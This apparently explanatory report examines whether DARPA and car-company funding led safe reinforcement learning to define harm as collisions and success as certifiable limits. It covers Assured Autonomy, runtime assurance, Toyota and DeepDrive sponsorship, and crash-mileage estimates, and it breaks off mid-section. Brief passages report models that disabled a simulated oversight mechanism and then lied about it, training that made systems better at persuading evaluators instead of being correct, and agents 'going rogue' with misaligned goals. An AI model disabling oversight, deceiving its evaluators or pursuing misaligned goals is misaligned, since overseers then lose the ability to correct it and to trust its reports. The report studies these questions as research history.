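# How defense and automotive sponsorship shaped the problem framings of safe reinforcement learning

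## What is safe reinforcement learning, and what would count as steering it?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error, without showing it the correct move. The machine tries something, receives a score for the result, and adjusts over many attempts to raise its total score. Engineers have applied the method to robots, board games and traffic signals, and developers now use it to fine-tune the language models behind chatbots. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch that tries to prevent harm, both during training and when the trained system is used.

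Much of the work in safe reinforcement learning defines harm as the machine entering a forbidden physical state, such as a collision, and success as staying within limits that an authority could certify. Military research offices and car companies have both funded this kind of work, and their funding may have shaped these definitions. To test whether it did, we need some vocabulary and a clear account of what would count as "steering" a field.

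*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), an open textbook, introduces the subject with a child learning to ride a bicycle. The state is the situation at a given moment, such as how far the bicycle leans, how fast it moves and what lies ahead. An action is what the child does next, such as turning the handlebars or braking. The reward is an immediate score, high for staying upright and low for falling. For a machine, a designer has to write the formula that produces this score, called the reward function. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "when the bicycle tips left, steer left", and learning means improving this rule.

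Two things make this hard. The consequences of an action often arrive late (a sharp turn now, a fall two seconds later), so the system has to maximise the total reward over time, not just the next reward. It also has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. The child learns partly by falling off, which is acceptable on grass, but learning from similar mistakes is much less acceptable for a car.

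### What "safe" adds

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that earn a high reward in problems where it also matters to perform reasonably or to respect safety limits "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during learning restricts what the agent may try while it trains, whereas safety during deployment restricts only what the finished policy may do. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, give a reason for each requirement in robotics. Guarantees about the finished policy are essential for certifying machines that work near people, and guarantees during learning protect expensive hardware.

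Even a large penalty in the reward function may not keep a system off the road, because the policy can trade the penalty against other rewards. Bista points out that if a designer sets the penalty for a collision at minus 100, the system may still choose the collision when it expects more reward elsewhere, or when the designer has scaled the penalty badly. A limit removes this trade-off. Some of the main methods impose the limit by capping an expected cost, and others check each action and replace the dangerous ones.

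The harm in "safe" reinforcement learning need not be physical. García and Fernández say so outright, and much of their survey concerns rewards that vary too much or are disastrous in the worst case. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list five definitions of safety. In one, people label the states and a safe system never reaches an unsafe state. In another, which is much more ambitious, safe systems "act, reason, and generalize obeying human desires". However, Gu and colleagues formally state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the policy maximises reward while keeping one or more expected costs below fixed limits. Their abstract gives driving and robotics as example settings. One survey cannot show how a whole field made its choice, but this one does show that the more ambitious definition was available to people in the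 field and had no counterpart in the formal statement of the problem.

### Alignment, wrong goals and deception

Alignment is the attempt to get an AI system to pursue what people actually want, even when the stated goal is faulty. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), much current work uses a narrower definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still cannot say what coherent goals, if any, today's models have.

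Goal misspecification occurs when the reward function or instruction differs from what its designer wanted. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) repeats the standard example in a summary of the classic list of AI safety problems: a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to clean faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on AI systems' answers made the systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

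A system deceives people when its behaviour gives them a false belief that serves its objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception only by a system's outputs and their effects, so the term implies nothing about whether the system is conscious. In one laboratory test the report describes, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

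If a designer thinks of the vase, they can declare "vase broken" a forbidden state and apply the standard methods of safe reinforcement learning. Those methods don't help with a vase that nobody thought to list. It is also not obvious how to declare deception a forbidden state, because a robot's state usually records positions and speeds rather than what an evaluator believes.

### What a problem framing is

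A problem framing is how researchers in a line of work define the problem they are trying to solve. It specifies what is given, what must be found, and what counts as success.

Safe reinforcement learning usually takes the reward function and the limits as given, and researchers look for a policy that earns a high reward within those limits, preferably with a proof that it does. In alignment, researchers start with people who have stated their wishes badly or not at all, so they must find the goal as well as the policy. They succeed if those people get what they wanted, which no score inside the problem can be trusted to measure.

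The contrast is a little too neat. Brunke and colleagues build their general statement of the problem from a model of how the robot moves, a cost function that expresses the task, and a set of safety constraints, any of which may be partly unknown at the start. The algorithm may therefore begin without fully knowing the goal, but it learns from data that include measured costs, which they treat as readings of the true cost function. Nothing in the formal problem tests whether the measured goal is the one people wanted. Brunke and colleagues acknowledge that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure of the formal problem. If those are wrong, the proof is still valid, but it applies to a different problem from the real one.

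The Singapore AI Safety Institute sets out a classic sequence from safety engineering: specify the behaviour, validate that the specified behaviour is desirable, design the system, and verify that it meets the specification. Safe reinforcement learning usually concentrates on design and verification. Goal misspecification is an error in the first step that validation ought to catch. Validation is a standard engineering step, so an engineering background alone does not explain why a field would neglect it.

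Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish formulating a problem from solving it, and observe that earlier surveys dealt mostly with solving. They compare seven common formulations, which all maximise a given reward but differ in how they define the safety limit. At least in this branch of the field, then, researchers have put considerable work into how to state the limit and have taken the goal as given. Wachi and colleagues add that the choice of formulation depends on the application researchers have in mind, so a sponsor who supplies the application may indirectly influence the formulation.

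### How a sponsor could steer a field

In the United States, the military research offices include the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the research offices of the army, navy and air force. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) call the Defense Department arguably the first major investor in artificial intelligence, and report that one leading university, Carnegie Mellon, gets 42% of its research funding from the department. The other sponsors are car makers and their suppliers, which fund university groups, run their own laboratories and write papers with academics. They have a commercial interest in avoiding collisions and satisfying regulators.

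A sponsor steers a field if, without the sponsor, the field would have answered at least one of the three framing questions differently. Paying for research doesn't by itself meet this test, since a sponsor can provide most of the funding and still leave researchers largely to themselves. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) cites an estimate that military sources supplied 75% of American funding for AI research between 1964 and 1974, but describes military funding as often non-directive.

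The simplest way for a sponsor to steer research is to choose which proposals to fund. Researchers whose ideas already suit the sponsor get more students and equipment than others, and nobody has to change their mind. Widder and colleagues quote a 2024 call for a Defense Department fellowship that invites "blue sky" research but requires it to relate to long-term national security needs. An applicant can read that requirement as a formality or as a hint, and the call alone does not show how the selectors read it.

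A sponsor can also supply the example problem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how DARPA, in the late 1980s, turned AI research away from grand claims about general intelligence and towards concrete learning tasks with shared data and a common score. On this account, DARPA had both the authority and the resources to make the practice a norm. The choice of example problem also shapes what counts as harm. If the shared task is driving, researchers take harm to mean a crash before anyone has explicitly defined it.

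A sponsor can also steer research by setting the metric, even without choosing the task. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of natural language processing researchers, senior academics remembered a period of "patient money", when DARPA grants required no deliverables, before metrics became a key condition of funding. One interviewee credited the change to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. These are memories from a neighbouring field, and they put the change more than a decade later than *The Benchmarking Epistemology* does, so the date is uncertain. Both accounts, however, describe DARPA using measurement to redirect research. For safe reinforcement learning, the worry would be that metrics favour work on collisions, which are easier to count than mismatches between a reward function and its designer's wishes.

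Steering is hardest to judge when a sponsor draws in people who were already interested. Widder and colleagues call this "mutual enlistment". Applicants learn to describe their problems in the department's terms because this improves their chances of funding, and officials write calls around techniques that academics have recently made popular. Both sides end up sharing a framing, and it may be impossible to tell which side it came from.

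Academics believe that funders do some steering. The *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report* (2024) describes a workshop where computing researchers repeatedly raised the influence of government and corporate funders on which problems count as valuable. The organisers deliberately invited nobody from government or industry so that participants could speak freely. The report is good evidence that the concern is widespread, but rather weak evidence that funders have this influence.

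### The claim, its rival and the evidence

This report tests the claim that military research offices and car companies, by some mixture of these means, led researchers in safe reinforcement learning to define harm as entering a forbidden physical state and success as staying within certifiable limits, and so to leave out wrong goals and deception. The main rival explanation is that the framing came from control engineering, which keeps machines stable and within bounds, and operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, and would have done so whoever paid for the work.

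The rival explanation, that safe reinforcement learning inherited its framing from older disciplines, has strong initial support. Brunke and colleagues note that control theorists have long studied safe decisions under uncertainty, and some of the risk measures that García and Fernández catalogue go back to work published in 1952 and 1972, well before safe reinforcement learning existed as a field. But the two explanations are not entirely separate, because a field could inherit its framing from a discipline that the same sponsors had supported for years. Widder and colleagues found that control theory was a lasting theme of one major series of American military calls for basic research in the late 2000s, until big data and network science took over around 2012.

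If the sponsors caused the framing, groups without such sponsors should tend to frame the problem in other ways, and framings should shift after the funding arrives. If the rival explanation is right, the same framing should appear in work that was funded by civilian science agencies or not funded at all. A middle possibility is that the sponsors spread a framing they did not invent.

Each kind of record is evidence for only part of this. Widder and colleagues assembled 7,187 documents from Defense Department calls for proposals issued between 2007 and 2023. They note that these documents describe research an agency hopes to fund. Learning what it bought would require the contracts. They picked documents for close reading and did not measure how often each theme occurs, so a striking passage from their collection may not be typical.

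A paper's funding acknowledgement names its grants and sponsors but seldom shows what each one paid for. One grant may have covered a student's salary and another a robot, and researchers sometimes charge work they had already planned to a new grant. Car companies probably also played a larger part than acknowledgements show, because an engineer employed by one lists it as an employer and may have no grant to acknowledge.

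A publication count shows how much researchers published under a given set of search terms. Brunke and colleagues estimate that the literature on safe reinforcement learning grew from tens of papers to more than a thousand in the few years after the 2015 survey. Almost any sponsor's total will rise in a field growing that fast, so the sponsor's share of the papers is more informative. That share still depends on the search terms. A search for "safe reinforcement learning" will miss work on faulty reward functions that researchers labeled "alignment", and will make their interests look narrower than they are.

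None of these records shows causation on its own. A persuasive case would need a funding call that specifies an answer to one of the three framing questions, later papers that acknowledge the resulting grant and adopt that answer, and comparable papers without the grant that don't adopt it. The comparison papers will probably be the hardest to find, since nearly everyone who works with robots has to consider collisions, whoever funds them.

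## What did military research offices ask for?

On 15 August 2017, Sandeep Neema, a programme manager at DARPA, briefed companies and universities on a new programme called Assured Autonomy. DARPA wanted ways to show that machines that learn, mostly vehicles, are safe enough to use. Neema named safe reinforcement learning among the topics of interest, so his slides are a fairly direct record of how a military sponsor described the field's problem to those it hoped to fund.

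### From unintended consequences to braking

*Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017) began by quoting a 2016 report from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board wanted the military to deploy autonomous systems only if it could trust them to work and to avoid "high-regret, unintended consequences". That phrase covers almost anything that could go wrong with AI, from a patrol ship hitting a rock to one competently pursuing the wrong goal. But the slide with this quotation also linked to a news report on a fatal Tesla crash and gave RAND's estimate of the billions of test miles a self-driving car would need, both of which concern crashes.

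On the next slide, Neema said the programme's goal was to assure learning systems well enough to "guarantee safety properties in adversarial environments". In computer science, a safety property is a statement that some bad event never happens, for example that a car never comes within a metre of a pedestrian. Someone has to specify the event before anyone can prove that it won't occur. Within two slides, the concern had changed from unintended consequences in general to preventing events specified in advance. There is a good reason for this, since nobody knows how to prove a theorem about consequences in general, but it is a large change and the slides include no comment on it.

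Neema then used car brakes to illustrate the difficulty. In a manual brake-by-wire system, the driver presses a pedal and electronics pass the command to the brakes. Engineers know how to make a convincing safety case for that. In an automated version that brakes to avoid collisions, a camera feeds a trained neural network, and a controller learns how the car responds. Neema's slide says nobody can provide assurance for this version. Everyone agrees what the brakes are for, so all the uncertainty in the example is about perception and control.

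### Where safe reinforcement learning comes in

Engineers often use an assurance case to argue that a machine is safe. They break a large claim, such as "the brakes work", into smaller claims and support each with evidence, usually test results. Learning undermines this method because the machine may behave differently after the tests. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* programme page, existing approaches assume that a system stops learning once it is in use.

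DARPA split the work into four technical areas. Teams in "Design for Assurance" would model a learning system and prove or test its properties before use. Much of their evidence would hold only under certain conditions. For example, a proof might show that a car stops in time as long as the camera images resemble the ones the network was trained on. Teams in "Assurance Monitoring and Control" would write software that checks such conditions while the machine runs and intervenes when they fail. Under "Dynamic Assurance", researchers would make the assurance case re-evaluable by a computer during operation. The last area, "Integration and Experimentation Platforms", was for organisations that could supply vehicles and simulators.

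"Safe reinforcement learning" is the caption of one of three pictures under monitoring and control. The other two are captioned "Enforcing safety constraints" and "Detecting distribution shifts", which means detecting when conditions differ from those the machine was trained on. The research challenges Neema listed include algorithms for "safety-aware learning" and monitors that enforce hard safety constraints, which are limits the system must never break. They don't include working out what the constraints should be. Safe reinforcement learning usually frames its problem the same way, with the constraints given and the policy to be found.

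García and Fernández had already published their survey of safe reinforcement learning, under that name, two years earlier, so DARPA did not invent the problem. At most, it picked one version of an existing subject and paid for more work on it.

The rules for bidders may have mattered more than the list of topics. Neema had the teams that supplied the vehicles write the shared test tasks, called "challenge problems", and barred those teams from winning awards in the other three areas. Everyone else had to describe at least one similar problem in their proposals, then apply their methods to the vehicles once the programme began. A group mainly interested in the mathematics of neural networks therefore had to show what its mathematics could do for a vehicle. The briefing provides better evidence of sponsors steering research by supplying the example problem than of any other way they can steer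 it.

### The ship and the evader

Neema's own example was an imaginary autonomous ship following a vessel that is trying to get away. The ship must obey COLREGS, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, which determine, for example, which ship gives way when two cross.

The task grows over three phases. In the first, the ship learns to recognise objects and to infer what other vessels can do and how they should behave under the rules. The researchers make an assurance case that the ship complies with the rules, and test it in simulation. In the second phase, the ship uses reinforcement learning or imitates human examples to learn the evader's tactics and choose its own course. The researchers now have to show in the assurance case that the ship still obeys the rules when a learned policy controls it. In the last phase, the ship also learns how both vessels move, the demonstration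 moves to a physical stand-in, and the researchers have to make an assurance case for the trailing itself.

So Assured Autonomy, at least on paper, sought assurance about the mission as well as about collisions. DARPA's programme page defines continual assurance as covering both safety and "functional correctness". Neema also asked for methods to verify liveness properties, which are statements that something good eventually happens, such as the ship regaining contact after losing it.

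For the purposes of alignment, the goal is still taken as given. In its launch announcement, DARPA (2017) promised tools to show that a system can satisfy "explicitly stated functional and safety goals". Suppose a designer rewards the ship for every minute it spends within a mile of the evader. The policy might learn to crowd the evader until it slows down, perhaps without breaking any collision rule. Trailing would still succeed under an assurance case based on that distance, even if the commander had wanted the ship to follow discreetly. The exercise verifies the ship against the written requirement, and the briefing contains no request to validate the requirement itself.

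Neema's request for simulations that provoke "unanticipated behaviors" comes close. A person watching the simulated ship crowd its target might well notice a problem with the reward, but someone would have to look at behaviour that had passed every formal test.

Neema's targets for the programme, which the slide labels as illustrations, were these:

| Target | At the start | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
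|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system the methods can handle | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
| Computing overhead of monitoring | not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the running assurance case | not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed for assurance | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth | a hundredth | a thousandth |

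A dimension here is a quantity needed to describe the system's state, such as speed or heading. Bidders also had to propose their own similar numerical metrics. All four targets measure how efficiently and at what scale a team can produce assurance, not whether the assured system does what its users want.

The last row deserves some suspicion. The programme aimed to cut physical trials to a thousandth, from between 10,000 and 100,000 to between 10 and 100. That is an excellent reduction if the requirements are right, but physical trials are one of the ways people find out that requirements are wrong. More simulation might make up for the lost trials, but only if the simulator reproduces the conditions the designers forgot.

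### Who took part and what they delivered

The vehicles came from Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an Army ground vehicle centre. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes what the teams had done with them after the first 18 months.

Researchers from UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on a self-taxiing aircraft that had to follow the centre line of a runway and avoid obstacles. The Berkeley team built VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, and the researchers added an "eyes-closed" safety kernel, which detects abnormal input and chooses a safe response. In a live test, the system detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the researchers degraded or covered the camera feed, the system stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. In a related demonstration, described on the Assured Autonomy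 Tools Portal, Collins Aerospace planted a simulated defect in a learned component of Boeing's taxiing software and showed a monitor intervening to keep the aircraft safe.

HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, worked on an Army off-road vehicle. Its software classified laser readings as ground or not ground so the vehicle could find obstacles along a planned path. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected structures on the seabed without a map. DARPA reports that this vehicle needed much less time and energy for its mission than before, but gives no figures. Neema said important work remained before anyone could use these technologies in the real world.

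In all three cases, harm means hitting something or losing control, and people choose the machine's task (follow the line, follow the path, inspect the structure). The underwater vehicle is the closest to an exception because the team gave it only basic guidance and let it work out the detailed steps, but a person still decided what to inspect.

DARPA also appears to have bought roughly what it asked for. HRL won a $9.96 million contract in May 2018 after a competition that drew 34 offers, according to the official notice in HigherGov's contract record, *FA875018C0092*. The notice describes tools for generating evidence of safety and correctness, techniques for monitoring during operation, and software for dynamic assurance cases. These match three of the four technical areas almost exactly. The Air Force Research Laboratory managed the contract, whose ceiling later rose to $12.6 million.

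Some of the pressure towards certification came from outside the military. The software company Galois joined the programme with Purdue, Rice, Oregon State and the University of Texas at Austin. On its *Assured Learning* page, Galois discusses civil aviation at length and explains that the certification rules for flight software make it extremely difficult if not impossible to put a neural network in a flight control loop. Anyone who wanted to fly a learned controller over a city would face that obstacle, regardless of who funded the research.

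The programme left behind a collection of software tools. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *Continual Assurance of Learning-Enabled, Cyber-Physical Systems (LE-CPS)* (2021) says they are publicly available for commercial and defense use, along with simulators, worked examples and publications. The abstract of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a later summary of the programme, also credits it with an "established community of researchers and practitioners in AI safety", workshops, and a competition in verifying neural networks. Programme summaries tend to be generous, but if this one is even partly accurate, the community may matter more than the tools, because people who met through these workshops would have learned to use "AI safety" for proofs about vehicles.

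### Backup controllers and the ground

Similar designs predate the safety kernel on Boeing's aircraft. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department-sponsored centre at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the Simplex architecture. It pairs a capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple one that they can. A monitor switches control to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which it can still recover. Designers can then change the capable controller freely, or replace it with a neural network, because the safety argument depends on the simple controller and the switching mechanism. Engineers now call this general approach runtime assurance.

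A well-known example on fighter aircraft is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force began fielding it on F-16s in 2014 and has credited it with saving several pilots, including one who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. The designers also took great care to keep it from interfering with pilots flying low on purpose.

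Military engineers were treating harm as a forbidden physical state well before safe reinforcement learning took off, and defense money helped them do it. In a fighter, this was a sensible division of labour because the pilot understood the mission and the software only had to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. It is less reassuring when a learned policy replaces the pilot, because nobody in the cockpit then understands the mission and the backup software still only prevents collisions with the ground.

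### What the other calls looked like

Assured Autonomy is a single programme, and someone who already believes that sponsors shaped the field would be likely to pick it. Widder and colleagues studied a much broader set of calls for proposals. They downloaded 46,175 from the federal government's grants database, kept the 9,292 that came from the Defense Department, and discarded everything that was not a PDF, which left 7,187 documents. They made the collection searchable and grouped calls with nearly identical titles, which revealed programmes that the department reissues year after year. They also fitted a topic model, a statistical method that sorts passages by the words they tend to share. After that they relied mostly on reading. They followed three recurring series of basic research calls over time and chose further documents from 101 results of a search for "AI" among DARPA's calls.

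Much of what Widder and colleagues found follows a pattern they call "one small problem". The official praises a method, names an obstacle to its military use, and offers money to remove the obstacle. In a 2021 call, for instance, the official notes the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning at games like chess and Go, then doubts whether it applies to "problems of practical interest". In DARPA's launch statement for Assured Autonomy, which Widder and colleagues do not discuss, Neema similarly speaks of tremendous advances in unmanned vehicles, then of how hard it remains to deploy them where safety is critical. Whoever names the obstacle also defines the research problem. If the obstacle is that nobody can prove the vehicle will behave as specified, the research problem does not include whether the specification is right.

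Their argument that officials and academics enlist each other rests partly on small changes of wording. In successive revisions of a 2013 social science call, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of a then-fashionable algorithm. But officials didn't always follow academic fashion. In 2017 and 2018, when deep learning was spreading rapidly through universities, they complained in some calls of its "crippling fragility", and in several they forbade bidders to use it.

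Widder and colleagues also describe "durable frames", ways of posing problems that persist for years and that new proposals are expected to invoke. Control theory was such a frame in one of the three series, the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, but only until about 2012. This timing weakens the case that military preferences produced the framing of safe reinforcement learning, because the field's rapid growth came after 2015. The earlier grants could have influenced the field later, through the students they trained, but the study has no evidence on this. DARPA was still using control theory in 2017, when Neema's diagrams showed the control engineer's standard loop of sensors, controller, actuators and "plant", meaning the physical machine under control.

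Widder and colleagues did not focus specifically on safe reinforcement learning, and they are open critics of American militarism. Their work provides good evidence of how officials present problems to academics, but it does not show how often those problems involved collisions.

### How much money was there?

Assured Autonomy was small by DARPA's standards, though nearly $60 million over three years is a lot for a small academic field. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.7 million for the 2018 fiscal year, $17.5 million for 2019 and a request for $25.6 million for 2020. DARPA's whole budget in 2020 was $3.46 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020), so the request was about three-quarters of one per cent of the total. A neighbouring programme on AI systems that can explain their conclusions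 got slightly more money in each of the three years, so DARPA was evidently willing to pay for other ideas of what makes AI trustworthy.

Totals for military autonomy research are much less certain. Working with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues searched the 2020 budget documents of DARPA and the armed services for keywords for *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (2020). Their total for DARPA's autonomy-related research in fiscal years 2018 to 2020 was $4.9 billion when they added up individual budget items, $7.4 billion when they added up the large programme headings, and $8.4 billion when they combined the two to avoid missing anything.

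The highest figure is hard to believe. DARPA's budget over three years comes to roughly $10 billion, so autonomy would account for more than four-fifths of it. The keyword list helps explain the high figure because it includes general words such as "algorithm" and "predictive". Konaev and colleagues warn that these sums are hard to estimate accurately, and advise readers to treat them more as a sign of priorities than as a record of spending.

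The budget items are quite informative about priorities. Of the 287 that matched the AI keywords, 198 also matched the autonomy keywords, and Konaev and colleagues describe the autonomy research as skewed towards unmanned systems. An academic seeking military AI funding around 2019 would often have found it tied to such systems. The Defense Science Board's concern with trust is much less visible, as only 18 of the 789 autonomy items contain the word "trust".

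### Values, intent and language models

DARPA's interests have widened since 2017, and the newer calls count against any claim that military offices recognise only physical harm.

The change began within the assurance programmes. In May 2022 DARPA issued a call for Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, a programme that combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. In a statement reprinted in IC News' *DARPA launches ANSR program*, its manager, Alvaro Velasquez, described trust as confidence in a system's ability to "perform an underspecified task". An underspecified task is one whose instructions leave something out, and alignment research starts from a very similar problem. But the programme again narrows a broad idea of trust to vehicle safety. Its final test is a reconnaissance exercise in which an autonomous system has to understand its surroundings and choose its manoeuvres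 while staying safe.

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) departs further from the pattern. DARPA wanted benchmarks for how well autonomous weapons could follow ethical principles, the laws of war and the commander's intent. These would measure things like the proportionality of force, the expected harm to bystanders and the system's ability to predict unintended consequences, rather than positions or speeds. The call funds only the benchmarks, not systems that might score well on them.

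It also keeps much of the older framing, even though the subject has changed. DARPA confines the work to doctrine, law and "ethical standards that can be enumerated", and hopes for "Autonomy Readiness Levels" modelled on the scales engineers use to rate the maturity of hardware. One target is for a benchmark to return the correct level in 95% of trials by the second phase. Success still means meeting a written standard that an official can check, although harm no longer means a forbidden physical state. An advisory group on ethics, law and society will consider whether the written standard captures the values, and DARPA will "review" the group's views.

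The clearest counter-evidence is DARPA's *AI Forge* (June 2026), a research agenda that the agency wrote with guidance from the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models. It draws on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies. *AI Forge* states that many AI failures are "failures of intent" and gives two causes. One is goal misspecification, defined much as alignment researchers define it. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which something a model learned works in training but fails badly in a new situation. DARPA wants models that detect their own uncertainty and stop to ask a person when the stakes are high. The agenda also calls for sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do, on the assumption that the agent's learned goals may differ from its operator's.

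DARPA made a similar assumption the same month in its funding call *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), which seeks groups of AI agents, built on language models and similar systems, that can carry out long missions without a central planner. The groups have to keep to the user's intent and withstand "agents going rogue by developing instrumental goals misaligned with mission". An instrumental goal is one that a system adopts as a means to something else. One proposed remedy is to monitor and adjust the model's internal reasoning while it runs. DARPA wants ideas from control theory, now applied to AI agents, as well as from AI, formal methods and game theory.

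In both documents, the right goal is whatever the operator or the mission requires. They treat a departure from orders as a failure, but do not discuss faithfully carrying out a bad order as one. This omits part of what some people mean by alignment, but it is very different from collision avoidance. The demand for proof has barely changed. DARPA still asks for "verifiable evidence" and still wants evaluations to support an assurance case, though now for AI agents rather than Neema's ship. DARPA issued all of these calls. The Navy and the Air Force run their own research programmes and may have different priorities.

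DARPA probably didn't originate the new ideas, because alignment researchers had already been writing about misspecified goals for about a decade. This fits rather well with Widder and colleagues' account of officials taking up what academics have recently made prominent. On LessWrong, a web forum popular with alignment researchers, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* in turn recommends the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into military use. DARPA is open about wanting influence, arguing in the agenda that a focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" towards capabilities that national security also needs.

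Any such influence would mostly come later. In June 2026, DARPA was still collecting the names of interested universities and had not yet set up the forum that would fund AI Forge projects. Proposals for the DICE programme were not due until 25 August.

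## What did car companies ask for?

In September 2015 Toyota promised Stanford and MIT about $50 million over five years for joint research centres on intelligent vehicles and robots. It hired Gill Pratt, who had led DARPA's recent Robotics Challenge, to direct the work. Toyota (2015) said its immediate goal was to help eliminate traffic casualties. Daniela Rus, who would lead the MIT side, hoped the research might produce a vehicle "incapable of getting into a collision".

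Four months later, in a speech published by Toyota (2016), Pratt described a slightly different goal, a car "incapable of causing a crash". A car can be in a crash without causing it, and Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to car makers, later based a mathematical definition of safety on that distinction.

### Toyota's projects and Berkeley's consortium

After the $50 million, Toyota put another $1 billion into its own laboratory, the Toyota Research Institute. The institute's *Toyota Will Establish New Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Company* describes the laboratory's purpose as bridging the gap between fundamental research and product development. In 2016 the institute committed $22 million over four years to the University of Michigan, according to Campus Technology's *U of Michigan AI Studies Receives $22 Million from Toyota* (2016).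 By May 2023, it had spent $100 million on university projects, which had led to more than 1,250 paper submissions (Toyota Research Institute, 2023).

The programme is still growing. Its 2026 phase supports 69 projects at 31 universities, according to Tsui in *Advancing Collaborative Research*. A university researcher and a Toyota researcher co-lead each project. This could give Toyota a lot of influence, because an academic who works with a Toyota colleague every week can learn directly what the sponsor wants instead of guessing from a funding call.

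But Toyota has not used the programme mainly to fund research on collisions. Its projects include folding laundry, fuel-cell catalysts and how groups make decisions. Tsui highlights one reinforcement learning project, at Carnegie Mellon, which aims to make the methods more efficient and easier to scale up. She doesn't mention safety in her short description of it.

Berkeley DeepDrive, a consortium at the University of California, Berkeley, gave its sponsors less control. In *Driver's Ed*, Clark (2016) reported for Bloomberg that Ford, Toyota, Volkswagen, Nvidia, Samsung, Qualcomm and Panasonic each paid $300,000. Together the payments could support 20 to 30 graduate students a year. Berkeley chose the projects. The companies could comment on proposals, meet the researchers and use the results commercially without negotiating another licence, but they could not delay publication. Researchers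 could hope to get driving data and time on the companies' simulators.

Commenting on proposals gives sponsors fairly little control when the university makes the final choice, but a professor who hopes they will renew their membership will probably read their comments carefully.

Parts suppliers also sponsored DeepDrive. The Auto Channel (2016) lists Bosch among the sponsors that October. ZF followed, and in 2018 Continental joined for five years, in addition to its existing partnerships with Oxford and a German AI research centre, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Continental wanted faster neural networks and ways to protect AI in safety-critical uses. Robotics & Automation News (2018) reported that the company also wanted the results in mass-produced cars as quickly as possible.

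Gardner Web's *ZF Joins Berkley AI Consortium* lists DeepDrive's topics as detecting pedestrians and their intentions, classifying scenes, and working out possible actions and control policies. Most of these concern perception. Neither DeepDrive nor Toyota appears to have issued anything as specific as Neema's briefing, which included test tasks and numerical targets. Car companies defined safety in detail in their plans for proving that a car was safe.

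### Why not drive the car and count the crashes?

A company selling driverless cars has to convince a regulator, and perhaps a court after a crash, that the cars are safe. The obvious way is to drive them a long way and count what goes wrong. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, an American policy research institute, calculated how far they would have to be driven.

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If a driverless car is exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death is its chance of covering one mile without a death, raised to the power *n*. That chance falls to 5% at 275 million miles. So if driverless cars drive 275 million miles without killing anyone, we can be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25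 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with a good chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the first calculation gives only 3.9 million miles for injuries, which the fleet could drive in two months.

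The time needed depends heavily on fleet size. At the same pace, 2,500 cars would cover 275 million miles in about six months. Kalra and Paddock were asking what companies could prove before selling the cars to the public, and knew of no fleet as large as 100 cars at the time. They recommended new test methods, pilot studies on real roads, and rules that regulators could revise as they learned more.

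At Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) made a similar argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* but arrived at 30 billion miles. They began with one death per million hours of human driving, assumed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer, and used an average speed of 30 miles per hour.

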